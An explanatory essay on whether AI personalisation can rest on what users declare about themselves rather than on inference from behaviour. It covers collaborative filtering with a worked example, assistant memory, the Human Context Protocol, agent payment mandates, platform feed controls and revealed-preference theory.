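# Can what users declare about themselves replace what AI systems infer from their behaviour?

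## How does a system come to represent its user?

Personalisation means changing what a system does according to who is using it. A film service orders its catalogue differently for each subscriber, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT can consider the asker's diet when answering a question about dinner. To do this, a system needs a user model, meaning whatever it stores or computes about a person in order to adapt to them. A user model can be as simple as a language setting, or it can be a long string of numbers that not even engineers could read as a description of anyone. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a guide to personalised AI from the Center for Democracy & Technology, uses "user modeling" only for the numerical kind, which software computes from patterns of behaviour. The wider sense is more useful for comparing the two kinds.

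A system can build a user model in two broad ways. Behavioural inference estimates a person's traits, aims or preferences from what they do, without asking them. A declared representation is a statement of identity, intent or preferences that the person writes or expressly approves, and can change. Most large services rely heavily on inference, but a growing number of researchers think users should provide more of the description themselves.

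### Identity, intent and preference

Identity covers the facts and affiliations by which people describe themselves. A user can declare a profession, a system can infer it from email, or an employer can vouch for it. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives "I am a recommender-systems engineer" as a typical declaration. Intent is what a person is trying to get done now, including any limits and exceptions. One of the paper's examples is a traveller who wants a quiet hotel near a venue, not a photogenic one. Identity changes more slowly than intent, which may last only a few days. The same traveller may want efficiency on a business trip and beauty on holiday.

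*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers rely on what they can record. A stated preference is one that a person reports, whether asked or not, as when a diner tells a friend that she prefers fish. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. If the same diner orders the burger on four visits out of five, the restaurant's owner may conclude that she prefers burgers. That conclusion could be wrong, since she may order the burger only because the fish costs twice as much.

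An ideal preference is what a person says they would like to want, as opposed to what they feel drawn to. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. Philosophers use the similar phrase "idealised preference" for what a person would want after rational reflection, with full information, plenty of time and no pressure. No one is ever quite in that position, so people can declare only the first kind, ideal preferences.

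### From a viewing record to a prediction

In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), Hu, Koren and Volinsky present an example of behavioural inference small enough to follow by hand. They wanted to recommend television programmes to people they couldn't ask for ratings. They had only implicit feedback, which is behaviour that a system treats as evidence of liking. Their data was a log of which channel each set-top box was tuned to, and when.

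The calculation starts from a number $r_{ui}$, which counts how many times user $u$ watched programme $i$ in full. A value of 0.7 means 70% of one showing, and 2 means two complete viewings. Hu and colleagues turn this count into two separate quantities. The preference $p_{ui}$ is 1 if the user watched any of the programme and 0 if not. The confidence $c_{ui}$ expresses how far to trust that 1 or 0:

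$$c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha r_{ui}$$

They found that $\alpha = 40$ worked well. The method makes the split because viewing time is a poor measure of how much someone likes a programme. A person may watch a favourite film once and a merely pleasant series every week. Repeated viewing does give some assurance that the first viewing was no accident. A programme that the user never watched gets the lowest confidence, 1, because the user may not have heard of it. The method still has to include unwatched programmes, because almost all the evidence of dislike is among them, and without them the data would consist entirely of things people watched.

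Next, every user gets a short list of numbers, $x_u$, and so does every programme, $y_i$. The predicted preference is the inner product of the two lists: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers, or "factors", stand for. The software chooses them to make the following sum, the loss function, as small as possible:

$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\,(p_{ui} - x_u^{\top} y_i)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_u \lVert x_u\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert y_i\rVert^2\Big)$$

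The first part takes the difference between the recorded and predicted preference for every pair of user and programme, squares it, and multiplies it by the confidence. An error about a programme the user watched repeatedly therefore adds far more to the total than the same error about one with no recorded viewing. The second part penalises large factors, which keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in the data, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. The software solves for the user factors with the programme factors fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats this about ten times.

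Ana, an invented viewer, watches a baking contest three times through, 70% of a war film, and none of a gardening series in four weeks. Real versions use between 20 and 200 factors, but this example uses one to keep the arithmetic short. Other people's viewing has already fixed that factor at 1.0 for the baking contest, 0.5 for the film and 0.8 for the gardening series. Baking and gardening have similar values because the same households tend to watch both. In this example, $\lambda$ is 10.

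| Programme | Times watched ($r$) | Preference ($p$) | Confidence ($c$) | Programme factor ($y$) | Prediction for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking contest | 3 | 1 | 121 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| War film | 0.7 | 1 | 29 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Gardening series | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.78 |

With the programme factors fixed, the value of Ana's own factor that minimises the loss is

$$x = \frac{\sum c\,p\,y}{\sum c\,y^2 + \lambda} = \frac{121(1.0) + 29(0.5)}{121(1.0)^2 + 29(0.5)^2 + 1(0.8)^2 + 10} = \frac{135.5}{138.89} \approx 0.98$$

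Multiplying Ana's factor, 0.98, by each programme's factor gives the last column. The gardening series, which Ana has never watched, scores well above the film she nearly finished, so it is a strong candidate for her recommendations. Her recorded preference for the series was 0, but because its confidence was only 1, that zero had little effect on her factor. If the confidence had been 121, as it was for the baking contest, her factor would have dropped to 0.63 and the gardening score to 0.50.

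Hu and colleagues tried the method on about 300,000 set-top boxes and 17,000 programmes. They fitted it to four weeks of viewing and then checked how near the top of each household's list it had placed the programmes that the household watched in the fifth week, leaving out anything already seen. A random order would put the average watched programme 50% of the way down. Ranking by popularity alone put it at 16.46%, and the full method, with 200 factors, at 8.35%. The confidence weights mattered a good deal: with 100 factors, the method scored 8.56% with them and 10.49% without. (For these trials they used a logarithmic version of the confidence formula, because video recorders running for hours a day had pushed some counts into the hundreds.)

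They acknowledged that a log can't show whether a viewer was asleep or a purchase was a gift. To account for televisions left on, they halved the weight of the third programme in a row on one channel and reduced the weight of the fifth to almost nothing. Predictions for the heaviest viewers were hardly better than for anyone else, possibly because several people shared those televisions.

Transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, have since taken over much of this work. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that takes as input up to 1,000 recent posts from a member's feed and what the member did with each. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Netflix that turns viewing histories into text, which a language model uses to rank the catalogue.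 This system beat the existing one in a large live trial.

### The same viewer writes it down

Suppose Ana could leave a note instead: "I like baking programmes, except the ones where somebody goes home in tears. Don't suggest any war films until my father leaves on Sunday. He chose the last one."

The system can recover very little of this from Ana's viewing. If she avoids the tearful contests, it enters each one as a 0 with a confidence of 1, the same as a programme she has never heard of. With enough like-minded viewers, one of the factors might come to track the distaste, but nobody could count on that. The time limit is even harder to recover, because a week without war films produces only a week of blanks, and nothing in them marks Sunday as the end. The system has already recorded the film her father chose as Ana's preference, with a confidence of 29.

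But the note has gaps too. It omits the gardening series, which Ana may not know exists. Her three sentences rule out a few of the 17,000 programmes and rank hardly any of the rest, and someone still has to decide which contests count as tearful. The note and the log hold different information, so changing the format of one cannot turn it into the other. This is true wherever the note is kept, including in the proposed profiles that people would own and carry between services.

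### Declared or inferred?

Privacy regulators sort personal data by how a company obtained it. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2020) separate what users actively provide, such as their relationship status, from what a company observes or infers. User models need a finer division, into four sources.

Users can declare facts about themselves or instructions for the system to follow. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 account of how ChatGPT remembers people, includes examples of both. "I'm vegetarian" is a fact about the user, and it can be false or go out of date. The system can follow or fail to follow an instruction such as "don't bring up Stan again", but the instruction itself is neither true nor false. The user doesn't have to give a reason for it, and a system that responded by storing "has fallen out with Stan" would be inferring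 something the user hadn't said.

Hu and colleagues worked with inferences from users' actions, and assistants now draw such inferences from much richer material. In January 2026 Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets its Gemini assistant use a person's email, photos, searches and viewing history. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, warned that hundreds of photos from a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that the user loves golf, when the user is there for a son who plays. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, adds the example of a receipt for heavy metal tickets bought as a present for a brother. The difficulty of recognising gifts, already known in 2008, remains despite newer methods.

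Inferences from a person's own words are the easiest to mistake for declarations, because the person wrote the words. If someone asks a chatbot about stairlifts three times in a week, the system may infer that they have trouble walking, but they have not said so and may be asking for a parent. Even a plain statement can lead to an inference. OpenAI lists "I live near San Francisco" under implicit preferences, since the user stated where they live and the software concluded that they want local suggestions. A workable test is whether the person wrote or approved the sentence that the system acts on. An inference then becomes a declaration once the user has read it and agreed to it, though leaving it uncorrected on a settings page does not count as agreement.

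Assistant memory, the notes that a conversational AI system keeps about a user for later conversations, mixes all four. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the material can include past chats, saved memories, files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, which the user writes as direct guidance. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details the user explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, but *Memory in ChatGPT* also includes details that ChatGPT saves as useful context. ChatGPT may call someone by a name they gave it or by the name on the account, and on a shared account these could be different people's names.

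Declared and inferred information have become more mixed as the software has taken over more of the writing. In 2024 ChatGPT wrote its memories during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. It now also processes past conversations in the background and writes its own summary, and the system, rather than the user, initiates most of what such memories contain. It also updates entries, so after July "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The user declared the plan, but the system inferred the visit from the date, and the new entry is wrong if the user didn't go. Users can read and correct the summary, but OpenAI cautions that it does not include everything ChatGPT remembers.

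### What "replace" could mean

The claim that declarations can replace inference has at least three meanings, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

In the most modest version, declarations replace the input data. LinkedIn has partly done this. Its ranking system uses a small language model to turn the profiles members write into numbers, and Hertel and colleagues report that this helps most for members with little recorded behaviour. For those with fewer than ten recorded actions, it produced a gain of more than 2% in a standard accuracy score for predicting which posts they would linger on. But the system still uses engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the chance that a member will linger, like, comment or share.

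Replacing the target is a bigger step, because the target is the outcome the system is optimized to produce. Li and colleagues want Netflix's ranker to prioritise long-term satisfaction and retention over short-term engagement. Logs don't record satisfaction, so they train on long plays and on strong explicit feedback such as a thumbs-up. A thumbs-up is a small declaration, so the target is already partly based on what members state. To replace it outright, Netflix would have to judge its recommendations by what members had said they wanted, and count a three-hour binge as a failure if the member had asked for one episode before bed.

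The remaining meaning concerns authority, or which source the system follows when the two conflict. Woodward suggests correcting the golf mistake by telling Gemini "I don't like golf". Venkatachary concedes that such corrections do not always hold, and that a user who has said "I don't usually eat steak" may get another steakhouse suggestion a week later. The system had taken in the user's statement as data, with no guarantee that it would override everything else on file. Liu and colleagues ask how a system should reconcile stated intent with observed behaviour, inferred long-term interests and the platform's own objectives, but leave the question open.

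A service could adopt any one of these without the others. It could still infer everything from behaviour but let a single sentence from the user overrule the result, or it could collect pages of self-description and use them only to keep people watching. Each job that a user model does, such as choosing tonight's programme or booking a hotel, therefore needs its own answer to whether what the person declares can take over as the input, the target or the final word.

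## What would a declared representation contain, and who would hold it?

Ana's note about baking programmes was three sentences of ordinary English, and most current designs assume that a user model could look much like it. Radlinski and colleagues argued in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) that recommender systems could represent people's tastes in natural language, which would make the systems easier to question and control. A "scrutable" profile is one that a person can examine and correct, as anyone could with "likes slow crime dramas" but not with Ana's factor of 0.98. They also expected written profiles to rely less on noisy observations and to be easier to move between services. Another film service could use the sentence about crime dramas, whereas 0.98 means nothing outside the model that computed it.

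In 2022 researchers still had to develop the algorithms for this. Language models can now do much of the reading. But readable text is not always declared by the user. Netflix's GenRec, for example, uses text that software generates.

### Why sentences are not enough

Liu and colleagues distinguish the profiles that platforms compute from those that assistants keep. A platform profile exists to improve matching, retention and sales, and users can influence it only indirectly, with buttons such as "less of this". A large language model (LLM) profile combines statements such as "My name is Kimi" with summaries of past conversations, in words that the user can read and correct. Liu and colleagues would add a user-controlled intent layer, which holds instructions for the present: temporary goals, short-term exclusions, situational trade-offs, and limits on what an assistant may do without permission.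 Ana's ban on war films until Sunday belongs in this layer because it doesn't describe anything lasting about her.

No single format is enough. Ana likes baking programmes "except the ones where somebody goes home in tears". Prose can record that exception, but software may interpret it differently from one day to the next. A tag such as "baking: yes" is unambiguous but loses the exception. An embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, lets a service search thousands of programmes quickly, but Ana could not find or edit the exception in it. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping all three: prose for the user, structured records for dates, sources and permissions, and embeddings for search.

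The drawback is that software must translate between the layers, and each translation can lose information. If the ranking uses the embedding, and the embedding doesn't change when Ana edits her sentence, she has corrected only a description of the user model. Liu and colleagues' position paper does not test whether the layers would stay consistent.

### The Human Context Protocol

The most developed proposal for a profile that people could carry between AI systems is the Human Context Protocol (HCP). *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a shared way for AI systems to read and update preferences that the user controls. The paper also appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 as a position paper. A further version, *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, lists the design principles: storage in natural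 language, sharing limited to a chosen scope, and strong authentication with revocation.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol* (HCP) describes a server that sits between an assistant, such as ChatGPT, and a memory manager, the software that stores and retrieves what the assistant needs to remember. The server does not depend on how either works, so the memory manager could be a plain log of conversations or an elaborate database. The server offers the language model three tools: schema definition describes how the preferences are organised, preference search retrieves them, and preference update changes them.

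Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop on portable memory, describes the machinery that such a system needs around those tools. Ana's store might contain these entries:

| Entry | Category | Source | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes baking programmes, except where somebody goes home in tears | Television | Ana wrote it | No end date |
| No war films | Television | Ana wrote it | Sunday |
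| Wants a reminder when the tennis starts | Television | Ana wrote it | No end date |
| May enjoy gardening programmes | Television | Inferred from viewing; low confidence | Next month |
| Takes tablets for blood pressure | Health | Ana wrote it | No end date |

A request from her assistant would then go roughly as follows.

1. When Ana connects the assistant, she lets it read and update her television entries. It receives a token, a string of characters that it must present with every request.
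2. On Friday evening she asks it to find something to watch with her father. The assistant uses the schema tool to see what kinds of preference the store holds, then searches for those about television.
3. A policy service checks that the token is valid and covers television. The assistant therefore can't obtain the health entry, whatever words it searches for.
4. A context router selects what this request needs. It sends the entries on baking, war films and gardening but leaves out the tennis reminder, which the assistant has permission to see but no use for.
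5. An audit log records which assistant read which entries, and when.
6. The assistant suggests a baking contest. Ana mentions that her father is now staying until Tuesday, so the assistant uses the update tool to extend the ban on war films. Any other assistant with access to her television entries will find the new date.

If Ana revokes the permission on Wednesday, the policy service will block the assistant's next search. But the assistant may have already copied Friday's entries into its own memory, and revoking permission at the server does not erase that copy. Stanford HAI wants protection to rest on operations that the system can enforce and audit, not on the recipient's goodwill, but its report does not settle how connected services should be made to respond when a user withdraws consent.

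The context router also has to guess from Ana's request that the tennis reminder is irrelevant on Friday, because she never said so. This is a much smaller inference than working out her tastes from a viewing log, but even a system that stores only declarations would have to make it. Stanford HAI adds that most memory systems now send this kind of filtering and summarising to an outside company's model. Private entries may therefore leave the user's computer before the router has decided what to share.

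It is also doubtful how much of an HCP store would consist of declarations. Shah and colleagues present the protocol as a replacement for signals inferred from behaviour. Stanford HAI's design accepts inferences as long as the system labels them and the user can see and correct them, because otherwise a passing phase could harden into a permanent description. One of its examples is Alice, a student who takes her mathematics profile from one learning service to another. Alice could declare that she has a placement exam in eight weeks and likes to see worked examples first. Her scores, 0.92 for linear equations and 0.48 for word problems, have to come from her work. Another example is a child's vaccination record, where a school needs the clinic's word and not the parent's. (The sample record lists a flu jab in October 2026 but gives its last update as February, a slip that a portable record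 would take to every new clinic.)

Identity needs outside confirmation too. The HCP demonstration uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that MCP's authorisation ties a token to an application, a user's consent and a set of permissions, but identifies the user only as an account. It doesn't establish which legal person holds the account, or whether that person is acting as a trustee or a company officer. An HCP profile could include "I am a pharmacist", but a service that sells restricted medicines would still need proof from another source.

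HCP is still at the prototype stage. *Loyal Agents*, the site of Stanford and Consumer Reports' joint project on consumer AI, lists an open-source demonstration, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab still describes a reference implementation as something it aims to create. In September 2025 the GitHub user dazzaji (2025) noted in *Monday HCP demo* that the demonstration's interface labelled some information "Encrypted" when the software did not encrypt it. The Lab has since made HCP the foundation of a wider research initiative, *Personal Portable Memory*, which also covers credentials and experiences.

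### Who keeps the profile, and who writes it?

HCP follows earlier attempts to let people hold their own data. One of these, Solid, gave each user a "pod", a personal data store with permissions they could revoke. Stanford HAI attributes Solid's slow adoption to the difficulty of running one's own store, the small number of compatible applications, and poor support for setting permissions in ordinary language. More generally, people would not keep updating such stores by hand. Language models reduce that work, since a person can now update a preference by mentioning it.

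*Data Portability Revisited* (2026) describes a stricter version of user-held data. The data stays in a private environment that only the user can access by default, and AI applications run inside it. An outside application needs a justification and permission before it can access a user's location or payment history.

The open-source project *me.md* uses a simpler format, a context file that belongs to the person and not to any one application. Its rules exclude transcripts, hidden psychological profiles and employers' monitoring data, and the file gives no agent permission to act without confirmation. Separate documents set out how to record who approved each entry and what "disable", "forget", "delete" and "purge" must do. The file is meant to be "small and true" rather than large and speculative, which limits errors but leaves more for an assistant to guess.

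A profile that the user controls can still be entirely inferred. *Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that records the pages a person visits and prepares three versions for sharing: the detailed history, keywords from it, or a selection from a fixed list of categories. In a travel-planning test judged by a language model, the categories achieved 97.2% of the detailed history's personalisation score. The user chooses how much to reveal, but software interprets the browsing. A cloud model picked the categories because the task was too large for many models that run on a user's own device.

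The Wise Marketer's *Cordial joins the Shopper Context Protocol* describes a protocol that lets retailers announce that AI assistants may query them, with permission, for a shopper's history, preferences, loyalty status and intent. This makes the information available to more assistants, but it still comes from the shop. If a customer has bought only presents there, a new assistant could mistake the recipients' tastes for the customer's own.

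### Spending limits and personal terms

A declaration needs to be more exact for shopping through an agent than for choosing a film, because the shop and the bank may later need evidence that the user agreed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, provides this evidence through mandates, which are records cryptographically signed by the user. If the user won't be present at checkout, an intent mandate states in advance what the agent may buy and under what conditions, such as a maximum price. If the user is present, they approve the actual basket. The Wise Marketer places AP2 at the checkout and payment stage, after the user's preferences have guided the search.

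The signature shows that nobody has changed the terms since the user approved them, but not that the terms expressed what the user wanted. Someone who signs a request for "a smart winter coat under $200" has set a price limit but left the agent to decide what counts as smart.

Even a spending limit can be ambiguous. dazzaji proposed adding purchase permissions to the HCP demonstration, and the sample permission allows an agent to spend up to $200 at Apple or Amazon until the end of 2025, excluding business expenses, digital goods and subscriptions that renew automatically. In the planned demonstration, the agent makes a $95 purchase from a trusted shop without asking the user, but must get approval with a one-time code for a $750 purchase from a new shop. The $200 limit is therefore the point at which the agent must ask, rather than the most it can spend. The plan also has the agent ask about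 a forbidden subscription, but in a parallel example about signing contracts, it must refuse a document of the wrong type. A user who writes "no subscriptions" could mean either "never" or "check with me", so the permission has to specify which.

Users can also declare what companies may do with their personal data. Visitors to a website usually accept its policy. Under IEEE 7012, a standard from the engineering body IEEE that supporters call MyTerms, the visitor's software instead offers the site terms from a short list of standard agreements, and the site can accept or decline. *Towards a decentralized data privacy protocol for self-sovereignty in the digital world* (2024) proposes a related system in which users manage their privacy preferences for every service in one place and tell services where to find them.

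Standard wording makes such terms much easier for a computer to handle than Ana's exception for tears, but they cover very little. A site's agreement to use Ana's data only for the service she requested includes nothing about what she wants to watch.

### The controls that platforms have shipped

Social media companies have introduced declarations on a far smaller scale, as requests within their own apps. In February 2026 Meta launched Dear Algo on Threads, its text-based network, starting in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* explains that a user writes a public post beginning "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of a topic. The request changes the user's feed for three days. Users can also apply someone else's request to their own feeds by reposting it.

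*Social media's next evolution*, a TechCrunch article republished by Ammon News, describes the private version that followed in June and similar tools on Instagram and TikTok.

| Control | What a user can state | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Dear Algo (Threads, February 2026) | More or less of a topic, in a public post | Three days |
| Your Algo (Threads, June 2026) | More or less of a topic, privately | One, three or seven days |
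| Your Algorithm (Instagram, reels from December 2025, main feed and explore page from June 2026) | Changes to the topics that Instagram thinks the user cares about, and more or less of a topic | No time limit given |
| Manage Topics (TikTok, 2024) | A slider for each preset topic; since 2025, filters that also catch related words | No time limit given |

These controls would handle only part of Ana's note. If she asked on a Wednesday for no war films, Your Algo could apply the request until Saturday, when her father would still be there, or until the following Wednesday. Researchers have built experimental tools that let people describe an entire feed in words, but the controls in released products deal mainly with topics.

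Behavioural ranking continues underneath the new controls. A Threads request temporarily adjusts a feed that the platform already personalises. Instagram's tool starts with topics the app has inferred, which the user then edits. Even the full intent layer that Liu and colleagues describe would sit above platform profiles without replacing them. The new controls add declarations to the ranking system's input, but there is little sign that they change what it optimises for. According to Ammon News, the companies offer the controls to increase engagement.

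### Why would a company accept a profile it does not own?

Platforms can profit from controls inside their own apps, but a portable profile would make it easier for users to leave. Wang, Lin and colleagues call sharing data with rivals a "dominated strategy" in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026), meaning that a platform does better by refusing to share, whether or not its rivals do. More users produce more data, which improves the service and attracts more users. The researchers expect platforms to do only the minimum even where the law requires portability, and cite Facebook's gradual restriction of outside access to its data.

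The makers of AI assistants face the same temptation. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) describes a "context flywheel" in which every conversation and uploaded file improves an assistant's results, and so makes it harder to switch to another. Stanford HAI concedes that the companies best placed to build rich personal profiles also gain the most from stopping users from moving them elsewhere.

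Shah and colleagues reply that HCP would make switching services easier and encourage competition. Users and new companies have good reason to want that, but it is also why an established platform would object. A new company has more to gain because, as Liu and colleagues note, a profile supplied by the user could reduce the "cold-start" problem, the difficulty of serving someone a company has no data about. LinkedIn's experience fits this, since written profiles improved its ranking most for members with little recorded behaviour.

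Wang and colleagues have a stronger reply, that users need not wait for platforms to cooperate. European law already gives people the right to obtain their data in a machine-readable form, and an AI agent can read files that few people could understand unaided. To test this, 15 participants downloaded their records and had agents predict what they would buy on Amazon over the following three months. Each agent ranked the real purchases among 40 other products. At least one real purchase appeared in the top five in 86.6% of trials with Amazon data alone, and in 90.0% with Google and YouTube activity added.

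The gain is modest, and the 351 trials came from only 15 people and used overlapping periods of their histories. The added data was also a record of behaviour, so the result supports pooling data under the user's control but doesn't show that declarations could produce the same gain. Platforms would still supply the products or videos from which the user's agent selects, so the agent couldn't recommend anything a platform didn't show it.

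Brookings' *Context maxxing* (2026) reports that millions of users of OpenClaw and other open-source agents already exercise more control over the information they bring to AI. As more people shop and search through agents, businesses may find it riskier to stay out of these settings. Jeremy Swift, chief executive of the marketing company Cordial, warns in The Wise Marketer that brands unable to bring context into them will "lose visibility". That gives retailers a reason to share what they know about customers with assistants, but not to let customers replace it with their own account of themselves.

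The assistant companies would have the most influence over whether HCP spreads, because a portable profile is of little use if the main assistants don't read it. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* describes a workshop on consumer agents that staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI attended. One group there committed to work on data portability tools and benchmarks for how well agents follow preferences. It also expressed interest in an open preference architecture, "potentially based on" HCP, but none of the companies promised to adopt one.

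## Can behaviour alone show what a person wants?

A company has little reason to read a portable profile if its own records already show what the customer wants. Economists have defended a version of the idea that behaviour shows what people want since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through what they buy at given prices, without assuming anything about the satisfaction they get from their purchases. His approach became revealed preference theory.

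The theory includes a test of whether someone's choices fit together. The diner who orders the burger on four visits out of five spends $60 in a month, on four burgers at $10 each and one plate of fish at $20. She could have spent the same $60 on two burgers and two plates of fish, so her purchases reveal a preference for the combination she bought.

Now suppose that the fish goes up to $30, and the next month she buys two burgers and two plates of fish for $80. Her old combination would have cost $70. She has paid extra for something she turned down when it cost the same, and no stable ranking of the two combinations could produce both choices. Samuelson's rule, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, forbids such reversals. If she buys combination $x$ at prices $p$, and later buys $y$ at prices $p'$, then

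$$p\cdot y \le p\cdot x \;\Rightarrow\; p'\cdot y < p'\cdot x$$

If she could have afforded $y$ when she bought $x$, then $y$ must cost less than $x$ when she buys $y$. If the fish had dropped to $10 instead, her switch would have passed this test, because the new combination would have cost $40 and the old one $50. Anyone can check this from her receipts without asking her anything.

That is a large part of the theory's appeal to a service with millions of users. Choices also involve giving something up. Someone who watches a two-hour documentary gives up two hours, whereas anyone can say in a survey that they love documentaries. People also choose in the circumstances where the service has to please them. On a Friday night Ana takes account of her tiredness and her father's company, which she might forget while filling in a form on Tuesday. She doesn't have to understand her own tastes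 to act on them. Behaviour also provides far more data. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) criticise this way of reading users in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, but even they accept that surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than observation does.

A defender of revealed preference can admit that some choices are mistakes. One present bought for a brother hardly matters among thousands of purchases, as long as the mistakes don't all favour the same wrong answer. When they do, a larger log of purchases makes that answer look more certain.

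### What a choice leaves out

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Daniel Hausman objected to treating choices as preferences. A choice depends on what a person believes and what is available, as well as on what they want. The diner may prefer fish but order something else because she thinks the kitchen has run out, in which case her order reflects that belief. *Private and Public Preferences* gives the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. He would rather riot than not, but he may only think it dangerous to stay on the sidelines, and may not want a new government. Sen added that people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think is right even when another option would leave them better off.

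People also have preferences about things they never get to choose, and a record of their choices can't show how they rank those things. A chess player would like her opponent to blunder, but she can't make the move for him. Ana would like baking contests to end without tears, but her television gives her no way to choose that.

Some philosophers also defend revealed preference. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that the theory needs a "limited mentalism", meaning that economists must take some account of a person's mind when they describe the options. The rioter's choice, for instance, might be between joining in and staying somewhere he believes to be dangerous. With the options described this way, a preference can still be a pattern in what people choose. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers a different complaint,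 that "she ordered the burger because she preferred it" explains nothing if preferring it just means ordering it. Vredenburgh replies that the theory explains choices by unifying many separate ones under a single pattern, and does not have to name a cause.

These are good defences of a modelling tool, but they don't help a streaming service much. Thoma's version requires a description of the options as the person saw them, which a viewing log doesn't contain. Ana chose "the war film my father wanted, while he is staying", but the log only records "war film". If the service only has to predict what will be on her screen, the log may be enough, since the service can learn that war films appear there in certain weeks. To find out what she would like to watch, it needs information that she has but the log doesn't record.

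### Three agents who act alike

A richer log would fill some of these gaps. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that one gap would remain even if the log were complete. They imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. Computer scientists call this complete description of behaviour a policy, written $\pi$. The observer wants to split it into two parts:

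- a reward function $R$, which scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it;
- a planner $p$, which turns those scores into actions, and which contains all the person's reasoning, sound or unsound.

A split fits the evidence if the planner, given the reward function, produces the behaviour, so that $p(R) = \pi$. But for any reward function, some planner makes it fit.

For example, Ana watches a baking contest when she is alone and a war film when her father is there, and no other situations or programmes exist. She might have any of these three sets of scores.

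| Situation | Programme | Rational Ana | Perverse Ana | Goalless Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Baking contest (watched) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Alone | War film | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With her father | Baking contest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With her father | War film (watched) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Rational Ana picks the programme with the highest score. Perverse Ana has the opposite goals but picks the programme with the lowest score, so she ends up with the same programmes. Goalless Ana ignores the scores and always watches baking when alone and war films with her father. All three watch the same things, but a service meant to help them would have to treat them differently. It should keep offering the contest to Rational Ana, but removing it from the catalogue would help Perverse Ana and make no difference to Goalless Ana. Watching Ana with her sister as well would add two rows to the table, but these could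 be filled in so that all three still made the same choices.

A wrong guess about what a person wants can leave them much worse off. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about a helper who has no idea which reward function is correct. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which the person loses at least half as much as in the worst possible case.

Perverse Ana is implausible, but Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't exclude her. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Any planner and reward function that fit Ana's behaviour are enough to generate it, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. Each of the three Anas in the table needs only the behaviour plus a short instruction, such as "give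 1 to whatever she does", so all three are among the simplest possible explanations.

A believable account of Ana, in which she has tastes and sometimes fails to act on them, must also specify which mistakes she makes, how large they are and when she makes them. People tend to let an irrelevant number affect what they will pay for something, for example, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that all this detail makes the believable account longer than the absurd ones, though they put this forward as a conjecture and not a theorem. They did prove that the believable account has a mirror image of about the same length. Reverse every score, have the planner seek the lowest instead of the highest, and the behaviour stays the same. Simplicity therefore can't even separate what Ana wants from its exact opposite. (Someone could invent a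 programming language in which the right answer was a single symbol, but they would have to know the answer first.)

To settle the matter, the observer has to bring an assumption about people to the evidence. Researchers often assume that people choose what they want apart from random slips, which would rule out perverse Ana. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this assumption too strong, because many human errors are systematic. They call such additions "normative assumptions" and think that people share a set of them, which is why two strangers can often agree about what a third wants. Their theorem therefore leaves inference from behaviour possible, provided someone supplies the assumption. Hu and colleagues supplied one when they set the preference to 1 for any programme that a household had watched.

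An observer may also learn something from how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his cards are better because he seems confident. If Alice were a computer program, anyone who could read the code would see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner to decide, provided the labels in the code meant what they seemed to mean.

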